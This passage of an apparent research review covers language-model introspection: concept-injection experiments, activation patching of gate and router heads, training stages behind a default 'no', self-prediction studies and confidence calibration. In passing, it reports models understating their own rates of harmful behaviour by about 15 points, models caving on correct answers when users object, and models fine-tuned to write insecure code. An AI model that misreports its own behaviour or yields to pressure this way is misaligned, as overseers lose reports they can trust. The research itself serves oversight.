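Developers do not inject vectors into models during ordinary training, so whatever lets a model report an injection presumably developed for some other purpose. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that responds when activations are unusual for the context. Such a mechanism might also respond to unusual states that arise without an injection, but none of these experiments measures how often it does.

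Performance is probably worse outside the laboratory, because in experiments the researcher picks the layer and strength that work best and the prompt tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one. A "yes" was therefore about twice as likely with an injection as without, and only 2 of the 50 answers given under injection hinted at the right concept. An agent that comments unprompted on its own state during a task is closer to this situation than to one where the prompt explains what to look for.

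Many of the states that users care about are also not anomalies. An agent that is unsure of a diagnosis, or about to choose the wrong tool, may be in a normal state for its task, and a mechanism that responds to anomalies would not detect it. Natural states also usually follow from the text, whereas an injected concept is arbitrary by design. If a hard question makes a model uncertain, an observer may predict the uncertainty from the question alone. The main advantage of injection is that researchers know the state and can change it without changing the text, and they lose this advantage when they study natural states.

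## What happens inside the model when it reports a change?

Two models could each report 40 out of 100 injections, with no false alarms, for different reasons. In the first, the injected vector might directly raise the score of the token "yes". In the second, a later part of the network might respond to activations that don't fit the context, and that response might lead to the "yes". The difference matters because the first model would miss any change that didn't push it towards "yes". Since both models have the same score, researchers have to intervene on the steps between the injection and the answer to find out how a model produces its reports.

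### Copying parts of one run into another

The main method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model twice on the same text, once with an injection and once without (the clean run), and saves the outputs of the network's components. They then repeat one of the runs, replacing a component's output with its value from the other run and letting the rest of the network continue from there.

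Swapping a component's value between the injected and clean runs tests its causal role in the report, which a probe can't do. Suppose the injected run ended in "yes" and the clean run in "no". If restoring the component's clean value changes the injected run's answer to "no", the report depended on that component. If giving the component its injected value changes the clean run's answer to "yes", it carries enough of the signal to produce the report.

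Patching can also give misleading results. If several components carry the same signal, overwriting one of them may change nothing. A patched run also combines activations that the network might never produce together, so small effects are hard to interpret.

Each layer of a language model has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each token separately. For each token t that it can read, a head computes a score from a "key" kₜ at that token and a "query" q at the current one. It turns the scores into weights and outputs a weighted sum of "values" vₜ, multiplied by a matrix W:

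sₜ = kₜ · q / √d  aₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)  output = W Σₜ aₜvₜ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. An injection at one token changes that token's keys and values in later layers, and an attention head that reads the token can pass the change on.

### Ten positions and "none"

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a task suited to patching. The prompt lists ten labelled words, such as "TOKEN 5: suppress", and the researchers either inject a concept vector at one of them or change nothing. The model has to answer with the label of the word where the injection occurred, or with "none". The researchers take whichever of the eleven permitted answers scores highest at the first output position, before the model has written anything from which it could infer the injection.

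The injected vector was three to six times as large as the activations it was added to. At the chosen word, the activations h became h + α‖h‖v, where v has length 1 and α was 3, 5 or 6 depending on the model. The settings that worked best injected the vector at or near the first layer, where activations still mostly represent the word being read.

On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of clean runs. Qwen3-4B named a position, right or wrong, in 62.3% of injected runs and 10.6% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. The ratio was similar for Gemma 3 12B but only about 2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

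The results behind these averages depend strongly on the labels, which were digits, letters or number words, in normal or shuffled order. With digits in order, Llama found the right position in 71.6% of injected runs and answered "none" in 70% of clean ones. With shuffled digits, it found the right position in 35.7% of injected runs and answered "none" in only 4 of 30 clean ones. Because it named a position in the other 26 clean runs, the likelihood ratio of such a report can't exceed about 1.15. The choice of labels can therefore make the report almost worthless as evidence, even though it has nothing to do with the injection.

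Zou and colleagues also chose favourable concepts by searching each model's English vocabulary and keeping the 300 words whose vectors the model located most accurately. For comparison, they sampled words that had passed a first round of screening but scored worst in the second. With ordered digits, Qwen located the vectors for these words in 1.7% of runs, Gemma in 18.3% and Llama in 21.0%. The success rate for an arbitrary concept would probably be much lower than the headline figures.

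Two controls show that neither a large disturbance nor an out-of-place word is enough to produce a report. In one, the researchers injected random vectors of the same size. Qwen located 0.8% of these, Llama 6.7% and Gemma none, and the models named positions about as often as with no injection, or less often. In the other, the researchers injected nothing but replaced one of the listed words with the concept word or a random word. The models picked out the replacement in 0.9% to 11.1% of runs, depending on the model and labels.

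Zou and colleagues take the first control as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, one that responds to any sufficiently large deviation. The control does seem to be evidence against a detector that responds to size alone. But they selected the layer, strength and concepts that worked for concept vectors, and didn't do a similar search for random vectors. A detector that responds only to anomalies in directions the network normally uses would give the same result.

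### Heads that control whether and heads that control where

Zou and colleagues first looked for attention heads that influence whether the model names a position at all. A search algorithm chose 32 heads from the middle layers, or 2.8% to 4.2% of all heads, depending on the model. Giving these *gate heads* their values from a clean run during an injected run made the answer "none" much more common. Conversely, giving a similar group values from an injected run during a clean run raised the share of runs in which Gemma named a position from 12.2% to 62.6%. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had smaller effects.

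They then patched heads one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Most heads made almost no difference, but in each model one or two heads in a single later layer had a clearly larger effect. Zou and colleagues call these *router heads*. An injection makes them read more from the token just after the altered word. The researchers tested this by injecting at one word while forcing the router heads to read the token after a different word. Llama then named the second word in 70% of runs and the word with the injection in 3.9%. The redirection worked less often in Gemma, which named the second word in 36% of runs and the word with the injection in 27.6%.

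To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues patched the gate heads and router heads at once. In one version, they gave the gate heads clean values and the router heads injected ones. In another, they started from a clean run and took the gate heads' values from an injection at position i and the router heads' values from an injection at a different position j.

| Average over six label formats | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
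|---|---|---|---|
| "None" in a clean run | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| "None" in an injected run | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| "None" in an injected run, clean gate heads | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| "None" in an injected run, clean gate heads, injected router heads | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Names j (router heads from j, gate heads from i) | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Names i (router heads from j, gate heads from i) | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

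When the gate heads had clean values, the models mostly answered "none" even though the router heads were still supplying a location. When the two groups came from different injections, the answer matched the router heads' injection. The two groups' roles overlap somewhat, since giving only the router heads clean values in an injected run also raised Gemma's rate of "none" from 23.8% to 38.2%.

The gate heads also help explain why the models locate some concepts better than others. Injecting a well-located concept changed the leading component of the keys 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injecting a poorly located one, but the heads' queries picked up that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. So whether a model reports a change depends partly on how well the change lines up with what these heads read, and a model may report one change and miss another of the same size. Removing the five largest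 components of the gate heads' response to the changed values cut correct reports from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma and from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen. In Llama, correct reports fell only from 69.3% to 57.4%, so it must also rely on something else.

### Features that produce the default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied free-form reports, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using essentially the same prompt as Lindsey. The model detected 38.2% of injections across 500 concepts, but the rate ranged from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "silk". When "irony" was injected, the model denied any injection and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

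Patching led the researchers to the MLPs, especially the one in layer 45. To examine it, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP using very many "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. They found about 200 features that promote the answer "no" and called them gate features, which are different from Zou and colleagues' gate heads. The most important gate feature normally responds to text leading up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as an injection gets stronger. When the researchers reset the top gate features to their no-injection values during injected runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

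Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of features that together suppress the "no" features. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. Resetting all the evidence carriers that feed the main "no" feature roughly doubled its activity, but resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no measurable effect. The model seems to answer "yes" because the evidence carriers suppress its usual "no".

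This account fits poorly with the idea that injections push the model along one "yes" direction. If they did, adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both cause a detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. Both directions led to a detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that the model usually misses.

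The two circuits look similar, but nobody has shown that they are the same. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head or attention layer was critical, while Zou and colleagues found that a few dozen heads were. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this. Zou and colleagues inject at one word in the middle of the prompt, so attention has to carry the effect to the end, where the model answers. In the free-form test, the injection continues up to the answer, and the MLPs can process it there. Macar and colleagues also tested heads one at a time, which could miss an effect spread across several heads.

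Their method has weaknesses that the ten-position task avoids. A transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, so a feature may reflect the approximation more than the network. Most of the analysis covers one model, Gemma, because it is the one with suitable public transcoders. Another language model judged whether each free-form answer counted as a detection, so any bias in its judgments affects every later step. The prompt also gives each trial a number, and the absence of false alarms was shown only for numbers 1 to 10. Some other numbers caused false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim it had a thought about apples.

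### What training adds

After only its initial training on text, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of clean runs and about 40% of injected ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The fully trained model detects injections at almost the same rate, but without the false alarms. Later training seems to have given the model a firm default "no" that an injection can override, as would be expected if the "no" features developed during that training.

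The circuit evidence supports the same conclusion. Patching revealed no important component in the base model, and the main "no" feature responded much more weakly to injections there. The second finding is less certain, because Macar and colleagues applied a transcoder trained on the finished model to the base model, where it may fit less well.

To find the training stage responsible, the researchers tested successive versions of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the false-alarm rate still exceeded the detection rate by 11.5 percentage points. The detection rate became the higher of the two after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. When the researchers ran DPO themselves, the detection rate was 14.4 points higher than the false-alarm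 rate. Randomly swapping which answer counted as better reduced this gap to 0.6 points. Training the model to imitate only the better answers left the detection rate 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate.

The subject of the training data mattered much less. Training on preference pairs about mathematics alone brought detections 7.8 points above false alarms. Macar and colleagues did not find out why comparing answers on unrelated subjects has this effect. Their own DPO runs on the Gemma base model reached a gap of only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished version, so the rest of Google's training must contribute something they could not reproduce.

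### When the model answers "no" but its activations differ

A default "no" can also hide information. For example, Gemma 3 27B never reported anything when "monuments" was injected. The evidence carriers were still active and partly suppressed the main "no" feature, but too weakly to change the answer.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the steering and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The steering could therefore affect the answer only through the keys and values the model had stored for earlier tokens.

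The probability that the model would answer "yes" was almost the same without an injection (0.2%) as with one (0.3%). The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" was much higher with an injection than without one, and approached 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This rise and fall appeared across their prompts.

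They also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. From the logit lens they computed the mutual information between the injected concept i and the predicted concept j, which measures how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the injection:

I = Σ p(i, j) log₂ [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

The maximum for nine equally common concepts is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The result at layer 62 was 0.61 bits with the prompt that had made the model deny almost every injection, and up to 1.66 bits with other prompts. The model identified some concepts much more often than others. It never identified "bread" or "cats", and in one condition it predicted "programming" in 43% of all cases, perhaps because its developers had trained it for coding.

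Changing the prompt brought some of the hidden signal into the answer, but nobody yet knows which prompt will work for a given model. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms. The improvement may not have come from learning that introspection was possible, because when the question was only whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless Latin filler helped more than the explanation did. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model then reported injections in 97% of clean runs.

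Lederman and Mahowald object that readouts of this kind show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The internal "yes" could also partly reflect uncertainty. Injection hardly affected answers to factual questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to some misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not trace the components that reduce the signal in the last layers, so the match with Macar and colleagues' "no" features is plausible but unconfirmed.

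A user can learn almost nothing from a "no" in the original condition. The model answers "no" in about 99.8% of runs without an injection and 99.7% of runs with one, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The model may answer "no" because the information is absent, because it never reaches the components that produce the answer, or because something later in the network overrides it. Distinguishing these cases requires inspecting the activations, which most users of commercial models can't do.

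Some of the denial seems to come from training models to refuse. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing harmful requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The false alarms made a "yes" less trustworthy, but a "no" became more informative. It had been 0.89 times as likely with an injection as without, and this ratio fell to 0.39. A vector that they trained into the model did better, raising detection of new concepts by 74.7 points with no false alarms.

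### Grounded reports and second-order representation

These experiments are good evidence that reports of injected changes are grounded. Zou and colleagues kept the text fixed and moved the injection, and the models' answers tended to change to match. Patching then identified parts of the route from the injection to the answer. Because they used only the first output token, the experiments also meet Lindsey's internality criterion. But a grounded report can still be wrong. When the researchers redirected the router heads, the models often named the wrong word even though the injection hadn't moved.

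The evidence for second-order representation is much weaker. Zou and colleagues found that location information in the router heads was not enough to restore normal reporting when the gate heads had clean values. They conclude that the network doesn't translate an altered activation directly into a label, and present this as indirect support for a metacognitive interpretation. The finding does count against direct translation, which is the simplest alternative. But a fire-alarm panel also has one part that determines whether the bell rings and another that shows which room is on fire, and nobody would say that the panel represents its own states. Singh and colleagues' threshold rule could have the same two parts.

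Macar and colleagues' results, if anything, support the simpler reading. Many of the evidence carriers are ordinary features for subjects such as geology, and the main "no" feature also responds to people saying "no" in ordinary text. Together, these features can produce a correct report of an injection even if no part of the circuit represents the altered state as the model's own.

Two experiments would help to settle this. Researchers could patch the same components while a manipulative prompt, rather than an injection, makes the model's state unusual. If the components responded in the same way, the circuit would be detecting unusual states whatever their cause. Researchers could also patch them while a model reports something that no experimenter induced, such as doubt about an answer. If patching didn't change the report, we would learn little from this circuit about the self-reports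 that agents give in ordinary use.

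## Does a model know more about itself than an outside observer can work out?

When nobody has altered an agent's activations, an observer can often work out its state from the text the agent has read. Researchers therefore test for privileged access by comparing a model's reports about itself with the predictions of an observer who has the same information.

### Giving two models the same evidence

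In the standard test, an experimenter records how model A behaves, trains both A and another model B on the same examples, and asks both to predict A's behaviour on new prompts. B can succeed only by learning from the examples and reading the prompt. A could do that too, so only its lead over B counts in favour of privileged access:

advantage of A = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

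In an invented example, model A predicts its own answers with 60% accuracy and model B predicts A's with 52%, which gives A an advantage of 8 points. A might just be better at this kind of task, so the experimenter swaps the roles. B predicts its own answers with 58% accuracy, but A predicts B's with 62%, so B's advantage is −4 points. If A's extra skill is worth the same number of points in both tests, averaging the two advantages cancels it and leaves an average self-prediction advantage of (8 − 4) / 2 = 2 points, so most of A's lead came from skill.

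*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this design to ask models about short answers they had not yet given. For example, the researchers asked what the second character of a model's output would be if it completed a certain sentence, or whether its next number in a sequence would be even. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran it on the real prompt to check. They trained each predictor on 30,000 examples and tested it on new datasets, but with the same kinds of question.

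Before this training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards, each model answered questions about itself better than the other model did.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, by 16.7 and 12.8 points respectively, so a general difference in skill can't explain both advantages. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

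Two further results suggest that the models were not just repeating patterns from the training examples. Those examples contained only a model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also learned something about their less likely ones. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it were well calibrated, it would predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. On a similar task, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training another model to predict Llama only brought it to 21.3. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

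Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". The researchers did not test this mechanism, but it would explain where the models failed. None of them did better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, perhaps because a network can't simulate a long text before its first output token. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time on such questions, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

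Self-simulation would count as privileged access, because B can't run A's network. It would not require the network to represent its own states, so Singh and colleagues say it meets only the first of their two conditions. Lindsey similarly thinks that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that the results don't demonstrate any explicit awareness of how the models process anything. Binder and colleagues concede that the ability has no practical use yet, since anyone who wants to know a model's answer to a short prompt can run the prompt.

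### An observer that is nearly a twin

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue that such differences alone could let A predict itself better than a very different B can. A's lead is more convincing when B closely resembles A, so their 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, include versions of the same OLMo model that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

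They chose a state that one can measure directly. For two sentences that differ in one feature, only one of them grammatical, a model's own preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives them:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model in words which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured its preference between the permitted answers. For every pair of models, A and B, they correlated A's prompted preferences with B's direct ones. If A has privileged access to its own state, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

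All the models judged grammar better than chance, both in their answers and in their probabilities, but the two methods agreed only weakly within a model, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than those of a twin or another model in the same family. The difference was significant only for unrelated models. An experimenter who had compared only unrelated models could have mistaken that difference for self-knowledge. A second experiment, on word prediction, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

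This weakens Binder and colleagues' result without overturning it. Their model B was unrelated to A, but they had trained it on A's behaviour, whereas Song and colleagues did no such training. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also points out that this case against introspection rests on null results. Any other result is hard to get with a near twin, because its probabilities are almost the same as A's. Even if A read its own probabilities perfectly, its reports would match the twin's probabilities nearly as well as its own.

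### Stored self-knowledge and current states

A model can also describe itself correctly because training has given it a lasting fact about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code. According to Song and colleagues, the models could then describe the behaviour, for example by saying that their code was insecure.

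Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the description quantitative. Singh and colleagues describe the study in detail and call it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options for 100 imaginary clients, such as one looking for a condo and another for a refrigerator. Each option had five numerical attributes. For each client, the experimenters drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used them to generate the example choices. The models saw the choices but never the weights.

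In a separate conversation, the experimenters asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The models' reports correlated 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights that drove their choices, explaining roughly a quarter of the variation. For the original models, which had never seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a refrigerator does not explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation.

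However, the original models were not as well informed as the fine-tuned ones. A different model trained on the same choices might also have been able to report the weights, and the controls that Singh and colleagues describe do not test this. An observer who has many of the model's choices can estimate the weights, since the experimenters measured them that way. Plunkett and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have updated the model's stored information about its preferences, in which case it would be recalling a fact rather than monitoring a decision. They also note that the weights are stable traits, not features of the computation behind any one answer.

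The same distinction applies to people. Someone who says "I'm a nervous flyer" over breakfast may be right, but they aren't reporting that they feel nervous at that moment. Similarly, a model's statement that it writes insecure code could be a good reason to review all of its code. But if the model says this before every task, the statement is equally likely whether or not a particular program has a security hole, so it doesn't help identify which programs have one.

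In Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour, nobody had taught the model new descriptions of itself, which suggests that self-prediction involves more than stored facts. But if training on choices can update a stored description, as Plunkett and colleagues suspect, training on new answers might also update one. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the state without changing the weights, as an injection does.

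### Larger models and broader questions

People usually want to know how an agent will behave across many situations, which is harder to predict than the second character of one answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer in each subject when the user objects. They asked the models to predict such rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

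Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. For the evaluation of exam answers, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average correlation to 0.24. But the models' answers to the same question about capable AI agents in general had a higher correlation with their behaviour, 0.28, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. A model's predictions correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models, an advantage of 0.02.

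On some evaluations the models behaved nearly alike, which left little individual behaviour to know about. On the evaluations of whether agents follow policies, however, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The models also made no special use of their own history. When they saw records of their past behaviour, their predictions scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, scored 0.28. The one clear effect of asking about "you" rather than a generic agent was that the models estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower.

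The three frontier models were not detectably better at this than the six smaller ones. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher on the evaluations that allowed a comparison, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible. When the models could see the test questions, their predictions contained a little information beyond the average behaviour of the other models, but skill at reading the questions could explain this.

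These results can be consistent with Binder and colleagues' findings. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the network represents a property of a single answer while producing that answer. No single run represents how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations, so the model may have no internal representation of that rate to draw on.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested had no advantage over another model even in identifying what had caused a single answer of their own. They asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what a model did. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 verified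 claims about Qwen, and again on the same number about Llama. Each model predicted how new edits would affect the other as well as the other did itself.

This conflicts with an earlier study by Li and colleagues, who found an advantage with the same two models on the narrower question of whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more training to appear across a broader range of questions. If the advantage comes from self-simulation, another possible reason is that the model would have to simulate a whole response to a prompt it had not received.

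*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Researchers had models explain their own behaviour and had models from other families explain it from the inputs and outputs alone, then measured how much each explanation helped a third model predict the behaviour. Self-explanations helped more in every family, even against stronger outside explainers. A model that reasons in text before answering has an obvious advantage because it has seen reasoning that the outsider has not, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way. Some self-explanations therefore seem to carry information that an outside model could not supply. Whether a nearly identical model could supply it is still open.

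### When the label comes from the model's own activations

Another approach is to ask directly about the activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues turned a model's activations into labels and tested whether it could predict them. As Singh and colleagues explain the procedure, the experimenter first runs the model on many sentences and records its activations h. The experimenter then picks a direction w and splits the sentences into two groups at a threshold c:

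label = 1 if w · h > c, otherwise 0

In a fresh run, the model reads a list of labeled sentences and predicts the label of a new one, without being told what the labels mean. Because the labels come from the model's own activations, correct predictions appear to show that it can read its internal state.

The direction w came from either a probe, such as the one that separates sentences about ethical violations from harmless ones, or a principal component. A principal component is a direction along which the activations vary strongly, and finding one requires no human labels. With the probe, the labels largely sort the sentences into acceptable and unacceptable acts. A model can continue that pattern by understanding the sentences, just as a person who had never heard of activations could.

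Singh and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by shuffling the ethical labels before fitting the probe. The resulting direction still assigned every sentence a label determined by the model's activations, but the labels no longer had anything to do with ethics. The models' accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

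For the principal components, a simple classifier matched or beat the models' own predictions when given the same number of labelled examples. It used only the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. The labels came from the activations, but someone reading the sentences could work them out.

The controls do not show that the models relied on the same cues as the classifier. Even a model with some access to its activations might have difficulty learning an arbitrary direction from a list of examples. Singh and colleagues claim only that the original results do not require privileged access, and they allow that a better version of the task might. Ji-An and colleagues had also found that models could shift their activations along a labelled direction on instruction. If the direction tracks meaning, a model could do this just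 by writing different content.

Singh and colleagues applied the same control to a study by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). In that study, a model reads evidence for a false answer, such as Rome being the capital of France. A measure called belief dominance compares the strength of the true and false answers across the network's layers, and the experimenters divide its values into three levels. The model sees 30 examples labeled with their levels, then predicts the level for new ones.

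For comparison, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input embeddings of just two names, either "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". The classifiers never received the rest of the prompt, so nothing in their input showed that it contained a conflict.

| Accuracy at predicting the level | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
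|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier, true and false answer | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up something simple, such as how common a name is, because models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. This comparison is less even than the previous one, since the classifiers had up to 450 training examples and the models had 30. Still, the classifiers reached the models' scores from the two names alone. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that injecting a vector for the false answer raised the model's estimate of that answer's strength. But if the model computes its estimate from the names, changing how it represents a name would also change the estimate.

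### The least a self-report has to beat

A model's weights and the text it processes determine its activations, so anyone with a copy of the model and the text could in principle compute its whole internal state. Privileged access is therefore always an advantage over an observer with limited resources. The weakest observer worth considering is a predictor that sees only the input, because whoever receives an agent's report can usually also see the agent's task.

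Beating this predictor shows that information from inside the network reached the report, but little more. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The text gives no clue, so an input-only predictor would be right one time in nine. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting, although it had not been trained to answer questions like a chatbot. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time when the network's weights were still random. The location of the injection is therefore easy to read from the trained network's activations, and partly readable even before the network has learned anything. Being able to report it does not imply that the model could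 report less accessible parts of its computation.

A report that doesn't beat the input-only predictor can still have a good likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a coding agent does 500 long tasks and 500 short ones. Half of its long solutions and a tenth of its short ones are wrong. It adds "I may have got this wrong" to 90% of the long solutions and 10% of the short ones, whether or not they are correct. The warning then appears on 230 of the 300 wrong solutions (77%) and 270 of the 700 correct ones (39%), a ratio of about 2. To find out what it adds to the input, one has to compute the ratio among tasks of the same kind:

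P(report | state present, input) / P(report | state absent, input)

Among the long tasks, the warning appears on 90% of both wrong and correct solutions, a ratio of 1. The ratio is also 1 among the short tasks. The warning therefore doesn't help an operator who can see a task's length judge whether the solution is correct, and an operator who can't see the length could use a line count instead.

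## Do ratings of mood and confidence measure the states they name?

An agent's confidence ratings are easier to check than its mood ratings. When an agent rates its confidence at 80%, researchers can grade its answers and compare the results with its ratings. When it rates its wellbeing at 7 out of 9, they can only compare that number with another measurement, usually a probe of the model's activations. The probe may itself be wrong, so if the two disagree, either could be at fault.

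### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence ratings match how often it is right. It can be calibrated without discriminating, which means giving higher ratings to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and it can discriminate without being calibrated.

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions, gets seven right, and rates its confidence at 70% every time. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N answers into groups with similar ratings and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group b by its size n:

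ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All ten answers are in one group, with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence, so the error is 0 and the calibration is perfect. But the ratings give no hint of which three answers are wrong. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUROC, compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(right answer has the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal)

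All 21 pairs here are ties, so the score is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The likelihood ratio of a 70% rating is 1.

A second model also gets seven right, but rates those at 60% and the three wrong ones at 50%. Its calibration error is large, at 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.43, yet its AUROC is 1. An operator could send every answer rated below 55% to a person and catch all three mistakes. With enough marked answers, the operator could also work out how often this model's 60% answers are right and adjust the ratings to match. No adjustment would let the operator use the first model's ratings to tell right answers from wrong ones, because those ratings don't contain that information.

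### How a model arrives at a confidence rating

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Most commercial models don't show users these probabilities, so people ask the model to state its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) traced where that stated rating comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

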